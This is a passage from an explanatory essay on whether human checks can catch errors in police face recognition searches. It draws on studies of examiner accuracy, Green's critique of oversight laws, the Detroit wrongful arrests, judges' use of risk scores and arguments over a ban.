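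The matrix is also less independent than it looks, because it uses records of the same behaviour as the model. If an officer recorded an offence wrongly, both the prediction and the check would be wrong. Analysts can still use the matrix to see that the model gave too much weight to a common behaviour, but they need separate evidence, such as DNA, to corroborate the prediction.

A face search could have a similar second window, showing for instance whether the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. Detroit's report form already has a space for this. The operator should see this information only after recording a decision about the faces, but the investigator needs it before doing anything else.

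## Can a human check be relied on at all?

Detroit's rules are based on the belief, shared by most police leaders, that a person can catch the software's mistakes if the procedure is good enough. Some critics think requiring a human check does harm because it makes bad software acceptable and leaves the officer who used it to take the blame. Others argue the software is now better than the people who overrule it, and still others want to ban face recognition from criminal investigations.

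### What trained people can do

When the Home Office published results showing that the national database's software returned more false matches for some groups, it said policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from this bias. It also promised that specially trained operators would make their own decisions about the replacement software's suggestions.

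Police also say, in a statement in Computer Weekly, that the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and has raised no false alerts there for several years. London's police say a pilot in Croydon scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. That is about 80 times better than the government's worst case of one in 6,000. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, could not check the claim because the force had not released its full evaluation.

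These figures are for live recognition, so they are weak evidence about retrospective searches, where an operator has to reject lookalikes from a gallery of millions.

The best evidence that training helps comes from a passport office. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants looked for a person in lists of candidates that the software had drawn from a large database of passport photographs. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and over 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

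Daily practice had apparently taught the passport officers very little. The examiners' advantage may come from their training, but their employers may also have picked people who were already good at the task. Even the examiners made many mistakes, although they worked with passport photographs rather than stills from a shop camera. The result supports a check by specialists, but not the same confidence in a detective who has taken a short course.

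The inspectors who visited British police forces in 2026 found that some officers treated the software's score as entirely accurate, according to Big Brother Watch's summary. Biometric Update reports more encouraging signs, including the inspectors' praise for FaceReveal, a program West Yorkshire Police uses to manage and analyse its searches.

Police could fairly reply that the inspectors saw good procedures badly applied, and that officers should apply them better. But officers compared the faces before they wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, and four fingerprint specialists wrongly agreed that a print was Brandon Mayfield's. Better-trained checkers will make fewer such mistakes, but nobody has measured how many would remain.

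### Does a required check excuse bad software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

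Green finds that an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve the output without thinking. Giving people discretion helps only if they overrule the right outputs, and in most of the research he reviews they choose badly. In trials of live recognition in London, for example, officers judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

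The rules on "meaningful" involvement do not define it, but Green finds that they usually expect three things of the checker:

- the authority to disagree with the software
- an understanding of how it works
- attention to all the other relevant information

Officials often already have the authority to overrule an algorithm. Explanations of its reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Green sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer.

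Green's larger complaint is that an ineffective check can help an agency get permission to use a faulty tool. The agency might not get permission on the tool's merits alone, but it can promise that a person will review every result. He argues that if officials would not accept the tool without a human check, they need evidence that the check works before they accept the tool with one.

Something similar happened when British police returned to a looser threshold in 2024, and the Home Office defended the system partly by pointing to the trained officers who review the results.

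Green would require an agency to publish a written justification before adopting a tool, including experiments on how people use it, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. An elected body or the public would then have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure since 2018, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. None of the 41 policies required an agency to test people and software together before adopting the tool.

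A test of the human check in face searches could give real operators candidate lists drawn from realistic pictures, including many lists without the offender. It would cost little compared with a national matching service.

Green's evidence has limits. Much of it concerns scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and his police officers trusted the software too much while his judges overruled it too often. He may also go too far in treating a weak check as no protection, since agreement from somebody as accurate as Howard and colleagues' volunteers roughly triples the odds that a candidate is the offender. The harm comes when officials treat that modest gain as conclusive, and then use worse software or skip the search for other evidence.

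### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who work with complex automated systems and bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. In her analogy, the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, says this can happen by accident or by design. According to Memex, a blog that carries an Observer column, her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight that crashed, and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

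Green sees the same pattern in Detroit. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, representatives of all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief at the time blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to use it in a city where most residents are Black.

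The chief's two statements are compatible. Software that is usually wrong can still produce useful leads, so a detective who skips the other enquiries deserves some of the blame. But a chief who knows that 24 of every 25 results are wrong also has a duty to make sure nobody can get a warrant with one.

Elish's image fits some face searches better than others. Pilots in an emergency may have only minutes to understand what an automated system is doing, while the Fargo detective had weeks to find out where Angela Lipps was during the thefts. An operator who has to distinguish a blurred stranger from his closest lookalikes is much more like the pilot, because the system leaves him with a task that most people cannot do. Disciplining him for a mistake will not make the next operator better at it.

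The law, too, often puts the responsibility on individuals. Alain Vizcay Osorio's claim in Kentucky is against the detective, and the detective's employer and software supplier do not have to defend the decision to use face recognition. Detroit's settlement is a counterexample, since the city paid Williams and had to rewrite its rules.

### When the software is better than the checker

The people who overrule the software may be worse at the task than it is. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that, in police work generally, algorithms are more predictable than people and less likely to skip a step. Mueller and colleagues' participants lost accuracy by overruling software that was right every time.

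*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. It measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing different people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median forensic facial examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96.

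When the researchers averaged the algorithm's scores with one examiner's ratings, the result was more accurate than the algorithm alone or two examiners together. People and software can make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

A simple model explains when this works. Suppose the software and the person make independent errors, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their sensitivities, on the same *d′* scale that Howard and colleagues used. After putting both sets of ratings on the same scale, their plain average has a sensitivity of

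(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √2.

Averaging in a human's judgment beats the algorithm alone only if the human's sensitivity, *d*₂, is more than about 0.41 times the algorithm's, *d*₁. If errors follow normal curves, the algorithm's score of 0.96 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2.5, the examiner's 0.93 to 2.1 and the student's 0.68 to 0.7. Under this model, averaging in the examiner would raise the algorithm's score to about 0.99, while averaging in the student would lower it to about 0.94.

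The critics of human overruling are therefore right that an unskilled checker makes the result less accurate when the checker's judgment counts as much as the software's. Software has also improved since 2017, so a checker now needs more skill. Giving less weight to the less accurate of the two would avoid the loss, but a police procedure in which one person accepts or rejects the match gives that person all the weight.

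The examiners in this test also rated the pairs independently of the algorithm. They did not see its scores, and a calculation combined the two sets of ratings. When an operator opens a ranked candidate list and then decides, the operator's errors are no longer independent of the algorithm's. Phillips and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for recording a separate human judgment, but much weaker evidence for asking a person to confirm what the software has proposed.

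### When the offender is not in the gallery

Accuracy on good photographs is not enough for police work, because many tests always include a photograph of the right person. If the offender is not in the database, software with no minimum score for a match will return an innocent person, even if it ranks faces perfectly. Either the software or the person checking it must be able to reject every candidate.

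The table compares two ways of using a search. In one, police accept the software's first candidate. In the other, a person can reject that candidate, and is as accurate as Howard and colleagues' volunteers were after a "same" verdict. The right result is the offender if he is in the gallery and nobody if he is not. The software has either no threshold or a threshold of 0.80, and its error rates are those the National Physical Laboratory measured for the Cognitec software.

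| Chance the offender is in the gallery | No threshold, accept | No threshold, person checks | Threshold 0.80, accept | Threshold 0.80, person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 98% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% | 99% | 74% |

A mediocre checker improves the results of a system with no threshold unless the offender is in the gallery in more than about 73% of searches. If the system has a good threshold, good pictures and a modest gallery, the same checker makes the results worse in most situations, because she rejects more than a quarter of the true matches.

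This count gives equal weight to a missed offender and a wrongly suspected stranger. If the offender is in the gallery half the time, accepting the software's candidate at a threshold of 0.80 wrongly identifies a stranger in about 1.4% of searches. A human check reduces that to about 0.3%, but the checker also rejects the real offender in about 14% of searches. So a person can make the system less accurate overall and still protect innocent people. That trade makes little sense if a match only starts an enquiry, but a great deal of sense if it leads to an arrest.

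The columns with a threshold are optimistic for a national search. With a gallery 100 times larger than the laboratory's, almost every search for an offender who is not in the gallery would return somebody, so the situation would be close to the one with no threshold. Poor pictures would also bring it closer to that.

### Judges who overrule the score

Not all professionals defer to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on American judges who receive a risk score, a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. They found no sign that judges relied too heavily on the scores, and at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

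Their best evidence is the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases. One group of judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from nine factors, and the other did not. Those who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting that a defendant would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly from the other group's, and this held across sex and race.

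Judges would often have reached the same decision without the score, so the 70% does not show how many cases the score decided. If judges chose the lenient option in 80% of cases and the tool independently recommended it in 80%, they would agree in 68% of cases by chance. The null result is also limited, because with two equal groups and an outcome that occurs in about 30% of cases, a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of three or four percentage points.

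Other studies in the review are consistent with the trial. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over the years, whereas growing complacency would have increased it. In a laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

Judges who disagree with a score are not necessarily right, however. Green reads the research on overrides as mostly discouraging, because judges tended to detain people the tool would have released and were often harsher with Black defendants than with White defendants who had the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not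 predict misconduct well.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they acknowledge that their selection of studies may be biased. Nearly all the evidence is American, and most of the tools studied are simple formulas.

A judge who reads a risk score has information that the score leaves out, such as the defendant's remorse or the details of the offence. But an examiner who reads a match usually has only the same two pictures as the software, and no other basis for disagreeing with it.

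Risk scores are also much less accurate than face recognition on good pictures. On the measure Phillips and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in one review. A judge who overrules such a score risks little accuracy. Judges set bail long before these tools existed, so they can form a view of a defendant without one. They also weigh things besides risk, such as punishment and deterrence.

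A defendant with a risk score is also in court because police arrested him for some other reason, whereas a face search picks the candidate because he resembles the offender.

The investigator is more like the judge than the examiner is, because she can find out where a candidate was on the day, information the software does not have. The crime-linkage analysts at the National Crime Agency also had separate records to consult. The research on judges therefore gives some hope for the investigator's check, provided she collects this information, but very little reason to expect an examiner to resist a convincing lookalike.

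Judges and operators share a problem in that their decisions hide their mistakes. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and police usually never learn that the real offender was on the list if the operator rejected him.

### The case for a ban

Green concludes that no form of human oversight could make Detroit's use of face recognition appropriate, and that only a ban on police use would remedy the harm. Several American jurisdictions had already passed bans when he wrote. He points out that the software was wrong in the vast majority of cases and that police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. He also objects that face recognition expands surveillance and violates civil liberties even when it is accurate.

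Better checking can address only the objection that automated recognition makes errors. For someone who objects to the surveillance itself, a reliable check makes matters worse, because it gives police a stronger case for keeping the system. Green agrees, arguing that even ideal oversight would legitimize tools that governments should not use.

Gikay (2026), who teaches AI and law at Brunel University of London, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that a ban or moratorium would take away a useful tool and prevent the collection of evidence needed for good regulation. He says earlier proposals of this kind would have stopped British police from learning to use the technology safely, arresting more than 900 wanted people in a year, and commissioning two independent tests of the software for bias. He compares the campaigners' objections to earlier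 opposition to security cameras. He would prefer stricter legal thresholds for more intrusive uses, approval from outside the police for some uses, and an independent regulator.

The bias tests are a poor example for Gikay's argument, because the laboratory used photographs of volunteers and could have done the same work even if no police force had ever run a search. Tests of how officers behave with real cases do require police to use the technology. But British police have searched faces on the national database since 2013 and still cannot say what became of most matches, so use alone has not produced the evidence Gikay wants.

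His argument about lost arrests is stronger. In London, software identified suspects about 2,100 times in a year. A ban would prevent the identifications that officers could not have made themselves, and some victims would see no one charged. Witnesses and officers also misidentify people without software, and nobody has compared the error rates.

Not all campaigners want a permanent ban. In Big Brother Watch's *Spike in the use of retrospective facial recognition sparks privacy concerns* (2023), a campaigner said that police should not use the technology without a lawful and democratic approach to it. After the 2026 inspection, Big Brother Watch accepted that retrospective searches may have a place if the law limits them in the same way as DNA and fingerprints. That is closer to Gikay's position than either side's language suggests. They disagree mainly about what should happen in the meantime.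 Gikay would let police continue while Parliament writes the rules, but Big Brother Watch says they cannot go on with the present settings and so few safeguards.

A moratorium would at least give police a reason to collect the missing evidence, because they would need it to start again. It would also have to stop officers from acting on matches from elsewhere. Fargo police acted on a search that West Fargo had run, and the alert against Jason Killinger came from a casino, so a ban on running searches alone would have prevented neither arrest.
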